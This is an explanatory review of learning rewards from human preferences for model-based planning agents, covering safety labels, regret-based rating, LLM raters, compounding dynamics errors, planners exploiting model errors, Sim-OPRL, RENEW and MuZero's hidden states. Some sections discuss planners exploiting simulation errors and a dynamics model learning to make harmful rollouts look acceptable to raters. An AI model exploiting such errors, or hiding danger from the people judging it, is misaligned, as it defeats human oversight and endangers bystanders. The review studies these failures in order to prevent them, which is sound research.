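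The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude |p − μ|, where p is the predicted probability and μ is the label, which is 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a safety preference. At the start of training, when p is 0.5, this magnitude is 0.25 for an ordinary preference and 0.5 for a safety preference. Once the gap reaches 1.1, p is 0.75, so the gradient is zero for an ordinary preference but still has magnitude 0.25 for a safety preference. Safety gaps therefore tend to keep growing after ordinary ones have stopped.

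This gives safety priority in training, but it doesn't guarantee a safe plan, because training ends with a finite reward gap between safe and unsafe segments. If the reward model is 99% sure that a safe segment beats an unsafe one, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. Suppose a plan lasts five segments, is unsafe in one of them, and makes faster progress worth 1.1 in each. It gains 5.5 and loses 4.6 compared with a slower, safe plan, so the planner will choose it. DROPJ's planner looked ahead by less than one segment, so the benefits of faster progress could add up only a little, but a planner with a longer horizon would be more likely to choose an unsafe plan in this way.

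The labels' effects on training also add up across the dataset. Where safety and performance conflict, more than two ordinary preferences for every safety preference would outweigh it at the start of training. In the 600 relabelled queries, about three quarters of those that at least one person answered involved an unsafe segment, which favoured safety regardless of the labels' strength. Because two unsafe segments always get a label of 0.5, DROPJ learns to treat clipping the kerb and driving across a field as equally bad, so it has little basis for picking the least harmful plan when every available plan is unsafe.

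The experiments support the more modest claim that stronger safety labels make the car safer. For any ordinary label, the car drove on the grass less as the safety label rose towards 1. Setting both labels to 1 made DROPJ effectively the same as DROPe. But weakening the ordinary label to 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.4, led to a few more steps on the grass, probably because the car drove worse overall.

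A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The user named the most serious problem in either segment before choosing between them, and each problem had its own label strength. This took 1,500 comparisons at about 9 seconds each, or nearly four hours. Another version had potholes but no other cars. There, grass had a label of 1 and potholes had a label of 0.95, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9. The resulting car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the two labels had the opposite effect.

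However, a weaker label for collisions with other cars also led to more pothole hits, because collisions pushed the car into potholes. When both potholes and cars were present, weakening the ordinary preferences no longer clearly improved safety. Some of those preferences were already about safety, since the user had marked down segments in which the car was merely heading for an obstacle.

A reward model can also learn from annotators' reasons by learning to predict them. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 human comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road robot. Besides choosing a clip, the annotator ticked reasons such as safe clearance or a shorter path. The reward model had separate outputs for the score and the reasons, but both used the same earlier layers, so learning to predict the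 reasons also shaped the score. Adding the learned reward to the task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5% across four test scenes. The robot that scored 67.5% had no human feedback, so this comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

### When a segment ends before the harm

The user who marked down a car heading for an obstacle was judging something that the segment did not show. The Bradley-Terry formula in its usual form assumes that raters compare only the rewards collected within each segment, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They propose that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

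regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a state. The segment with the lower regret takes the place of the one with the higher score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

A robot might start on a plateau, six steps from its goal. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, so V(start) is 10 − 6 = 4. One segment shows it taking three steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking three steps in the opposite direction, to the edge of a cliff. Each segment has a partial return of −3, so the usual formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them.

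| Segment | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 − (−3 + 7) = 0 |
| Towards the cliff, and able to turn back | −3 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 4 − (−3 + 1) = 6 |
| Towards the cliff, too fast to stop, with a fall costing 50 | −3 | −50 | 4 − (−3 − 50) = 57 |

With a difference in regret of 6, the formula predicts that 99.8% of raters will prefer the segment heading for the goal. But if the robot can turn back, regret counts only the six wasted steps, because V assumes that the robot will act optimally from then on. A rater who expects the robot to keep going the same way will treat the segment more like the one in the bottom row, so the answer depends on what the rater thinks the robot will do next.

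Knox and colleagues tested both explanations on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people recruited online. They taught participants the rewards in a game about a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, then showed them pairs of short paths. Predicting the answers from partial return gave an average cross-entropy loss of 0.62, and predicting them from regret gave 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, but with larger datasets both explanations were good enough. Participants seemed to consider prospects, though regret left much of their behaviour unexplained.

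If raters judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by partial return, the system will give a low reward to states near the cliff edge. This may do no harm, because the best plan loses nothing at any step and every other plan loses something. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake.

The learned reward has no fixed zero point. If it is slightly too high at every step, the best plan gains a little reward each time, and the robot does better by never finishing. A second problem arises if the agent keeps an old value estimate, because it then counts the robot's prospects twice. The plan towards the goal scores 0 + 7 = 7 and the plan towards the cliff scores −6 + 1 = −5, a gap of 12 when the true difference is 6.

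Designers can try to make raters answer the way the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Showing people each segment's partial return or regret shifted their answers towards that measure, although nobody told them to use it. Showing these values requires knowing the true reward, so this method can't work in practice. Training people to calculate one of the measures also shifted their answers towards it within the same game. In a new game, people trained on partial return continued to use it, but those trained on regret did not, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

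This problem is worse for safe-or-unsafe labels, because the rater has to decide whether a car one frame away from a crash is safe. For dangers such as a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose treating closeness to the edge as unsafe. This also lets people record unsafe examples without driving over the edge, but how close is too close depends on the speed. Showing raters a longer segment is simpler if the dynamics model can predict reliably that far ahead.

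### Labels and rollouts from language models

A language model can answer far more queries than a person. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the rater for eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. The model received the coordinates of the arm and the object as text and chose the better of two 10-step segments.

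On the button task, its choices matched those of a program that knew the true reward 58.2% of the time, not much better than chance. Early in training, both segments usually showed the arm failing in slightly different ways. The researchers then asked each question twice, with the segments in the opposite order the second time, and discarded the pair if the answer changed. Agreement rose to 64.8%.

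They also had GPT-4o-mini write an improved version of the better segment, starting from the same position, and automatically labelled it as preferred. With this addition, agreement rose to 72.3%, because the arm improved and its attempts became easier to tell apart. The system still discarded over a third of the pairs. The trained arms did about as well as those that learned from the program's labels, and better on some tasks. GPT-4o, a larger model, gave more accurate labels at about 20 times the price. Both models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models.

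The segments GPT-4o-mini wrote didn't have to obey physics. Tu and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the reward model scores each state separately and only needs to learn which states are closer to the goal. That may be true for pressing a button, but it would be risky in the warehouse. A language model could write a route straight through a shelf or a person, and the system would record it as better than a real detour. No human judged any of the segments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels matched what people would want.

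Machine labels may save little human time on tasks of this size. Each task used up to 2,000 queries, which a person could answer in about four hours at the speed of DROPJ's users. Machine labels are more useful when training needs answers at all hours or in much larger numbers. DROPJ performed badly when safety answers were wrong, so a rater that is right 72% of the time should not decide what is unsafe.

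Another way to save human effort is to learn more from each answer. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) also trained part of the reward model to predict the next state. The model could then learn from everything the agent had experienced, including behaviour nobody had labelled. The table gives the performance of the better of two versions of the method, as a percentage of what an agent achieved with the true reward.

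| Simulated task | Standard method, 500 labels | Standard method, 50 labels | With next-state prediction, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 74% | 21% | 66% |
| Four-legged walker | 56% | 38% | 65% |
| Running cheetah | 86% | 35% | 70% |

With a tenth of the labels, the method came fairly close to the standard result on two tasks and exceeded it on the third. But one of the two versions failed completely on robot-arm tasks, and all the labels came from simulated raters. A planning agent already has a dynamics model, so it could reuse what that model has learned with little extra work.

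### What a usable dataset should contain

These experiments suggest what to record when people judge the rollouts of a planning agent.

- The dataset should include rollouts that the planner rejected as well as those it chose. The reward model has to score every candidate, and it can't learn why the others were worse if raters only ever see the winner. A user's own drives add situations that the planner would not have proposed.
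- It should include unsafe outcomes, which a user can create inside the dynamics model without hurting anyone. Raters should also see near misses, so that the reward model learns where danger begins.
- Each rollout needs its own safety label, separate from the comparison, with the reason and the moment at which it became unsafe. A comparison between two dangerous routes still produces a winner, and only an absolute label records that neither is acceptable. Designers can later use the same label for a penalty or a constraint.
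- Each record should state whether the rollout reached a natural end or the system cut it off, and what the instructions told raters to assume about the rest.
- A second person should answer a sample of the queries, above all those about safety, where an error rate of 15% was enough to ruin DROPJ.
- Raters need a way to call a rollout unrealistic, separate from the option to say that they can't decide. DROPJ had one skip button for both, and its two labellers each skipped at least 172 of the 600 queries. With separate buttons, the researchers could have told how many of those were hard choices and how many were errors in the dynamics model.

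## What happens when the simulation is wrong?

A rater can skip a rollout that makes no sense, as DROPJ's users did. Errors that look normal are more dangerous, because the rater will judge the rollout as if it were going to happen. The plans an agent chooses also contain more of these errors than one might expect, because its search favours any plan that the dynamics model overrates.

### How errors grow along a rollout

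To look eight steps ahead, a planner uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how small one-step errors can grow this way until the prediction is too inaccurate to use.

Suppose that each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and that one step can multiply an existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

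ε + ε·L + ε·L² + … + ε·L^(H−1)

When L is above 1, this grows roughly like L^H, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. For example, a warehouse robot's predicted position might be off by up to 1 cm per step. If L is 1, the error over the eight steps of route B is at most 8 cm. If L is 1.5, it can reach 49 cm, enough to cause a collision where the simulation showed a safe distance. Over the four steps of route A, the error with the same L stays around 8 cm. If L is 0.5, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 2 cm.

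The last steps of a long rollout are much less reliable than the first. Shorter rollouts reduce this problem, as they may have in DROPJ, but they can end before the harm occurs. Asadi and colleagues propose a model that predicts the result of a whole action sequence directly, without feeding its own predictions back in. They report that this led to better action choices than a one-step model did.

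### Why planners find the errors

Model exploitation becomes more likely as the agent simulates more plans, because the highest-scoring plan is then more likely to be one whose score is inflated by errors in the dynamics model.

With the penalty of 6 for contact, route A is worth 0 and route B is worth 2. Suppose the model predicts B correctly, but its scores for variations on A have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner simulates 10 variations on A, the best will score about 1.5 on average, and the robot will usually take route B. If it simulates 1,000, the best will score about 3.2, so the extra search will lead the robot to take the worse route and brush past the person.

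*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in published dynamics models that predict image features. In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round, and the researchers executed its current plan after every round, without replanning. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

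The team tested 13 combinations of dynamics model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Replanning doesn't prevent all of these failures. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the agent succeeded 70% of the time with replanning, and adding a check for faulty plans raised this to 81%.

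The simulation is wrong partly because search tends to produce unusual actions, for which the model has little training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) addresses this by correcting the planner's trajectories and training the dynamics model on them. Restricting the planner to familiar actions is simpler, but it only partly worked for Tian and colleagues. In the Wall task, it reduced the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose from 52% to 37%. In the cube task, that share stayed at 16% because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

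The faulty plans also came with realistic predictions. In the Wall task, all but one had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image is. No one viewed these predictions, but a rater who saw only the final image would probably have found nothing wrong.

The actions were better evidence. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the agent's action between two consecutive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This "round-trip check" raised success in the Wall task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time across the tasks. Raters might also do better if they saw the planned actions next to the predicted images.

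Theory also gives reasons to expect exploitable errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a dynamics model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. A warehouse model that wrongly predicts a safe gap beside the person would rank route A above route B, so it is exploitable. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, except for models that rank every policy correctly or rate them all the same. The proof shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The two policies may be almost equally good, or the planner may never find them. The paper also introduces a weaker standard and derives how far ahead an agent can plan while still meeting it.

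The paper also shows that any such reversal could instead have come from a wrong reward function combined with correct dynamics. So someone who sees only that the agent chose a bad plan can't tell which model is wrong, and may correct the reward model when the mistake is in the dynamics model.

### A shortcut through the wall

In RENEW's maze example, one rollout takes 3 steps through a wall and the other takes 7 steps around it. If reaching the goal adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1, the rollouts score 7 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 98% of raters asked which rollout does the task better would choose the one through the wall, which is impossible.

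A reward model trained on these answers may learn to reward crossing walls. The planner will then choose the shortcut, and the agent will walk into the wall. Replanning may not help, because the dynamics model still predicts a way through, so the agent may try it again.

A rater who notices the wall could vote for the longer route instead. But the reward model is trained only on the vote, not the reason for it, and may learn to score longer routes higher. ReQueST's realism term would not screen out the shortcut either, because it relies on the same faulty dynamics model.

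A button for flagging unrealistic rollouts would at least keep the affected pairs out of the preference data. The faulty prediction would remain, however, so the agent would still have to correct it or avoid plans that depend on it.

### Sim-OPRL: avoiding what the model can't predict

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) takes the avoidance approach, with a method called Sim-OPRL. The setting is offline, so the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. A hospital, for example, might have records of past treatments but could not let an agent experiment on patients.

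1. Several dynamics models learn from different samples of the recordings. Where they disagree about what an action would lead to, the system treats the prediction as uncertain.
2. Several reward models learn from the comparisons collected so far. For each one, the system trains a policy inside the simulation that does best under that reward model, with a deduction for uncertain predictions.
3. The system simulates rollouts of these policies and picks the pair on which the reward models disagree most about the rater's choice.
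4. The rater answers, the reward models learn from the answer, and the system returns to step 2.
5. Once the budget of queries runs out, the system trains a final policy to maximise the average predicted reward, with deductions for uncertainty about both the dynamics and the reward.

Pace and colleagues describe the choice of queries as optimistic about rewards, because a policy is worth asking about if it would be best under at least one plausible reward function. If the rater dislikes it, the system has used one query and learned something about the reward. The system gains nothing from asking about an uncertain prediction, because a preference doesn't show what would actually happen. The final policy has to be pessimistic about rewards as well as predictions, since it will act on whatever errors remain.

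Suppose three reward models put the penalty for contact in the warehouse at 2, 6 and 10. Route A is worth 4, 0 or −4, and route B is worth 2 in every case. A is best under the first model and B under the other two, so the system asks the rater to compare them. Now add a route D through a corridor that appears in none of the recordings. If the corridor is open, D takes three steps and is worth 7, but the dynamics models disagree about whether it is open. A deduction of 6 for this disagreement reduces D's value to 1, so the system doesn't ask about it and the final policy doesn't use it. If the rater gives no further answers, the final policy takes route B, because it deducts value from A for reward uncertainty.

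This caution can steer the robot away from a corridor that is in fact open. A high enough predicted reward can also outweigh the deduction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a stricter method, MOReL, which ends a rollout once its uncertainty passes a threshold. Both methods depend on the measure of uncertainty, and models trained on similar recordings may all make the same mistake. If they all predict that the robot can pass through a wall, they don't disagree, so the shortcut loses no points.

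### What more comparisons can't fix

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse Sim-OPRL's policy can be than the best possible one. With high probability,

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ H·R_max·C·√(k₁/N_o) + 2κ·√(k₂/N_p)

Here V is the expected total reward, H is the length of an episode, and R_max is the largest possible total reward. N_o is the number of recorded transitions and N_p is the number of comparisons. C measures how poorly the recorded transitions cover the situations the best policy would encounter, and κ depends on the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. The factors k₁ and k₂ depend mainly on how complex the models are and change only slowly with more data.

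The first term is the loss from errors in the dynamics model, and it shrinks with more recorded transitions. The second is the loss from errors in the reward model, and it shrinks with more comparisons. If the first term is 15 points and the second is 20 after 100 comparisons, the total is 35. Ignoring the slow changes in k₂, 400 comparisons would reduce the total to 25 and 10,000 would reduce it to 17, but no number of comparisons would bring it below 15. If the recordings contain nothing like the best policy, C can be infinite, so the formula gives no guarantee.

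A poor dynamics model also makes comparisons less useful. The number needed to come within a target distance of the best policy is proportional to

1 / (target − loss from the dynamics model)²

With a target of 20 points, a dynamics model that costs 15 points requires four times as many comparisons as one that costs 10.

The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, so the actual loss can be smaller. Pace and colleagues construct an example in which errors in the two models cancel out, and the agent does better with a learned reward than it would with the true one. But this depends on luck, and extra comparisons would not reliably produce it.

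Sim-OPRL was tested on five simulated tasks. The table gives the number of comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, averaged over six runs. The baseline, OPRL, collects comparisons of recorded behaviour and picks the pairs with the most uncertain answers. PbOP collects comparisons of behaviour in the actual environment, so it can keep improving its dynamics model.

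| Task | OPRL, recorded behaviour | Sim-OPRL, simulated rollouts | PbOP, actual environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, a very small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid navigation | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running cheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the sepsis simulation, a model of how patients respond to treatment, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many comparisons as OPRL but three times as many as PbOP. Pace and colleagues take PbOP's advantage as a sign of how much a good dynamics model matters. They also suggest that hospitals may prefer to show experts simulated patients, because real records are confidential. However, each simulation's known reward supplied the preferences in place of a human rater, so the experiment doesn't show whether doctors could judge these rollouts.

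Sim-OPRL and OPRL differ in where their rollouts come from and in how they choose among them, so either difference could explain Sim-OPRL's lead. Pace and colleagues attribute it to asking only about policies that might be best. OPRL instead asks the questions whose answers reveal most about the reward, and some of that information may concern behaviour that no good policy would involve.

On the Star problem, performance dropped when the researchers removed the deduction for uncertain dynamics from either the choice of queries or the final policy. Sim-OPRL needed more comparisons when it had fewer recordings, as the formula predicts.

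### RENEW: correcting the dynamics model with human judgement

More recordings would reduce the first term, but they may be dangerous or impossible to collect. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people which of two predictions is more realistic. Someone who can't drive a forklift can still see that it shouldn't pass through a shelf.

Their method, RENEW, first computes how likely a segment is according to the dynamics model:

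ℓ(segment) = sum over its steps of log P(next state | state, action)

It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula with ℓ in place of the reward:

P(A more realistic than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))))

For segments of one step, this simplifies to P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities for the two predictions. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that an agent walking into a wall comes out on the other side, and a 30% chance that it stops. The formula then predicts that 67% of raters will find passing through more realistic. When raters choose stopping instead, training shifts probability towards stopping. Once the model gives passing through a 5% chance and stopping an 85% chance, the formula predicts that 94% of raters will choose stopping.

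Comparisons are an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch because they show only which of two guesses is better, and both may be wrong. An observed transition records exactly what happened next. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that they needed about 1 million comparison labels to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Labeling that many would take a person more than 800 hours at three seconds each.

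RENEW therefore starts from a dynamics model that already works fairly well. It trains several copies of the model and requests labels for situations where their predictions disagree. In the maze experiment, each copy had learned from 500 transitions, and each query offered four possible next states. Choosing the most plausible state gave three labels, one for each state it was preferred to, so 1,600 labels required about 530 choices. The table shows the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

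| Maze size | Before feedback | 1,600 labels, untargeted | 1,600 labels, RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Targeting helped most in the smaller mazes. In the two largest, the difference was about 2 percentage points and could be due to chance. Targeting also preserved what the model had already learned. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, 100,000 untargeted labels made the model slightly worse, while the same number of RENEW labels improved it. In two simple control tasks with continuous states, however, untargeted queries did better when each query offered two candidates. The candidates there tended to be very similar, which would make them hard for a person to tell apart.

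A 10 × 10 maze has up to 400 combinations of cell and move, so the 97.2% accuracy reached after RENEW could leave about 11 wrong predictions. If errors fell at random, a 7-step rollout would be free of them about 82% of the time, up from about 40% before feedback. But a planner doesn't choose its steps at random, and one wall wrongly predicted to be passable is enough for a shortcut if it is in the right place. The researchers measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but did not test whether a planner still exploited the remaining errors.

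A program produced all the labels by choosing the candidate closer to the true next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method a diluted form of ordinary training, since a program with access to the true next state could simply provide it. As evidence that people could provide the labels, they cite WorldModelBench, a project with 67,000 human annotations of generated video, in which people reliably recognised physical violations. Every query in the RENEW experiments showed a single step, so the experiments don't test whether people could find an error in a long rollout. RENEW is meant for obvious violations and would be less useful against the realistic-looking failures that Tian and colleagues found.

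### Why approval should not train the dynamics model

RENEW uses people's judgements to train the dynamics model, which is safe only if those judgements are about realism. Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot adjusted its dynamics model to make rollouts score higher with raters. Route A is worth 0 because the model predicts contact with a person. If the model learned to predict that the person steps aside, the penalty would disappear and A would be worth 6 again. Raters would see a harmless rollout and approve it, but the robot would drive exactly as before and the person would be in the same danger.

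The two kinds of question therefore have to train different parts of the agent.

| Question | Likely answer in the maze | Part to train | What the other part would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which does the task better? | The 3-step route through the wall | Reward model | The dynamics model would learn that agents can pass through walls |
| Which is more realistic? | The 7-step route around it | Dynamics model | The reward model would learn that slower routes are better |

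The first question also needs rollouts that are physically possible, or the reward model may learn to value crossing walls.

Mixing the two is easy when one network does both jobs. In RAP, a single language model proposes actions and predicts their results. The log-probability of a rollout under such a model is

sum of log P(action | state) + sum of log P(next state | state, action)

If developers tuned the model with DPO on whole rollouts that people liked, training could raise the probability of the actions or of the predicted outcomes. The model might learn to propose better actions, or it might learn to predict that a person in the way will step aside. Developers could discourage the second by counting only the actions in the loss, but training a shared network can still change its predictions, so it is safer to use separate networks for actions and predictions.

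It is fine for a dynamics model to help predict approval, but problems arise when training favours high predicted approval whether or not the prediction is correct. MuZero, by contrast, trains its internal states to predict rewards accurately, so a state that leads to a low reward should produce a low prediction.

Judgements of realism have a different advantage in that developers can check them against the environment. If raters say the person will step aside, developers can compare this with what people do in recordings. Raters may still be biased, for instance by dismissing a rare accident as unrealistic, so observed transitions, wherever they exist, should take precedence over raters' judgements.

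### When the agent can't see the whole state

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its current state and mispredicts the next one, but it may also be wrong about its current state. For example, Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies how such errors affect what an agent learns from preferences. The agent never sees the true state. It maintains a belief, a probability for each possible state, and uses an imperfect model of the environment to update it after every action and observation. Raters compare recorded trajectories rather than simulated ones, but the agent still has to infer the states in them.

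Their first result concerns how far the belief can drift from the one a correct model would give. After t steps, the expected error is at most

c·(1 − α^t) / (1 − α)

where c is proportional to the errors in the model. The number α depends on how quickly the environment makes the agent's starting state irrelevant and on how informative its observations are. If α is 0.5, the error never exceeds 2c, however long the trajectory. The proof requires α to be below 1, which means that different starting states must often lead to the same next state. A maze with predictable moves doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the warehouse. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it may be too strict for environments with little randomness.

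The second result is an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound shrinks with more comparisons, as in Sim-OPRL, and the other parts depend on errors in the agent's beliefs. When the belief error is small, those other parts are proportional to its square root. Once the number of comparisons reaches roughly a constant divided by the belief error, further comparisons improve the bound very little. The constant may be large.

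Sim-OPRL's formula adds the loss from the dynamics model to the loss from the reward model. Here, errors in the dynamics model also distort the learned reward. Suppose a rater dislikes a recording in which the warehouse robot passes close to a trolley, because someone is crouching behind the trolley. If the robot's model assigns almost no probability to a person being there, the system may learn that raters dislike trolleys. More comparisons like this could make it more confident, and the robot would then avoid trolleys but still drive too close to people it can't see.

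## What if people cannot see what the agent is simulating?

In the trolley example, the rater could see a person who was missing from the robot's model. Conversely, a planner can use information that the rater never sees. This risk is smallest when a dynamics model predicts images, because the rater can watch them. It is greater when the predictions are lists of numbers that don't correspond to an image, and greatest when a network plans without a separate dynamics model.

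### What a predicted image can leave out

ReQueST, DROPJ and the apple-collecting agent of Rahtz and colleagues all show rollouts as images. A decoder usually learns to produce these images by minimising the average error over all pixels, and small objects barely affect that average. According to *Dreaming* (2020), this is why small but important objects often end up in the wrong place or disappear.

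The apple-collecting agent's images had 96 × 72 = 6,912 pixels. Suppose a hand reaching into the aisle covers 16 of them, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the decoder erases the hand and gets each of those pixels completely wrong, the average squared error rises by 16/6,912, or 0.0023. Making the whole image too bright by 0.05 adds 0.05² = 0.0025. Correcting the brightness would therefore reduce the training error slightly more than restoring the hand.

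*Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022) found this kind of failure in a task where a robot arm has to reach a red block. The images predicted by DreamerV2, an earlier agent in the Dreamer line, did not capture the block's position. The paper's own model captured it but ignored the blue and orange blocks, which were irrelevant to the task. *TaskSense* (2026) filters the camera image before it enters the dynamics model, so that irrelevant detail takes up none of the model's capacity.

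Leaving out irrelevant detail makes planning more efficient but is risky for feedback if the task reward determines what is relevant. The warehouse reward has no term for people, so a filter based on it could remove the person before any rater sees the rollout. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) uses outlines of the relevant objects as a training target, and designers could include people among those objects.

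Another option is to keep more of the image. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) argues that compressing images into compact codes can lose details that matter, and uses a diffusion model to predict the images instead. Its agent set a record on a standard Atari benchmark among agents trained entirely inside a dynamics model. Sharper images give raters more detail to judge, but the predictions they show can still be wrong.

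### Value equivalence in MuZero

MuZero has no decoder, and its hidden states only have to support predictions of reward, value and policy. The underlying idea is value equivalence. A model is value equivalent if, for every state, every policy in a chosen set and every value function v in a chosen set,

average of r + γ·v(next state) in the model = average of r + γ·v(next state) in the environment

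Only these totals have to match, so the model's states can omit anything that doesn't affect them. Suppose the warehouse robot is one step from the shelf, and the last step takes it past either a person or a stack of boxes. Under the task reward, both states are worth 10 − 1 = 9, so a value-equivalent model can represent them with the same list of numbers. A decoder added later could not show which of the two was there, because the list would be the same for both.

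With the learned penalty of 6, the state with the person is worth 3 and the one with the boxes is still worth 9, so the model now has to represent them differently. Human feedback can therefore make a model like MuZero's represent people, but the raters first need something to look at. They could judge executed behaviour or the rollouts of another dynamics model that predicts images.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that enlarging the sets of policies and value functions leaves fewer acceptable models, until only the true dynamics remain. Small sets permit a small model, but that model may be wrong about everything outside them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses a related definition that requires only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value, and interprets MuZero's training in those terms.

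### How accurate is MuZero's model?

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero achieves value equivalence in practice, using 30 agents trained on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 trained on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted the rewards of the agent's own behaviour accurately over a few steps, but the errors grew as the rollouts got longer and were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

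The team then removed the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search, so the search considered all actions equally. They also replaced the value estimate with random rollouts to isolate the dynamics model's contribution. The unguided search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. He and colleagues conclude that the learned policy saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts fairly well.

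These agents learned from ordinary rewards, but the result suggests a problem for human feedback. If raters' answers give the usual plan a low reward, the planner has to evaluate plans it has rarely tried, for which its dynamics model is least accurate. New recordings of the agent carrying out those plans would help, so developers may need to retrain the model on them after changing the reward.

### Adding a decoder to MuZero

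A developer can train MuZero together with a decoder, which encourages the hidden states to hold enough information to redraw the screen. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) did this for two board games and three Atari games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. The decoder had little consistent effect on how well the agents played. In Breakout the average score was 359 with it and 383 without, while in Ms. Pacman it was 4,529 with it and 3,733 without. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had also found little change in performance, though the model became more faithful to the environment. Making rollouts readable may therefore reduce performance only slightly, but these rollouts come from a modified MuZero and don't show what a standard one represents.

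In Go and in Gomoku, a game where players try to place five stones in a row, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few steps and blurry after 20. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, especially small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even when it only had to reproduce the current screen. The agent still played well, so its hidden states presumably contained information about the ball that the decoder could not recover. A rater couldn't tell from these images whether the paddle was about to miss the ball.

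Raters could also reject good plans because the images look wrong. Guei and colleagues found impossible positions in MuZero's Gomoku search trees, including ones reached by placing stones on occupied points or by playing on after the game was over. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry. Yet for about ten steps past the end of the game, the search's value estimates still accurately reflected who had won.

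MuZero can play well despite such errors partly because its search averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. Averaging has limits, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search used thousands of simulations.

### Planning inside a network

MuZero played Atari games well with only a single simulation per move, which amounts to following its learned policy without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. If so, a network might plan internally, without producing a rollout that anyone could extract and decode.

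The best evidence for this comes from Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers studied DRC, a type of recurrent network that learns by trial and error and has no separate dynamics model or search procedure. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Its memory has the same grid layout as the board. The network solves more levels when given extra computing time before its first move.

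*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for plans. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. For each square, one probe predicted whether and in which direction a box would later leave it, and another predicted how the agent would next enter it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had more time to compute.

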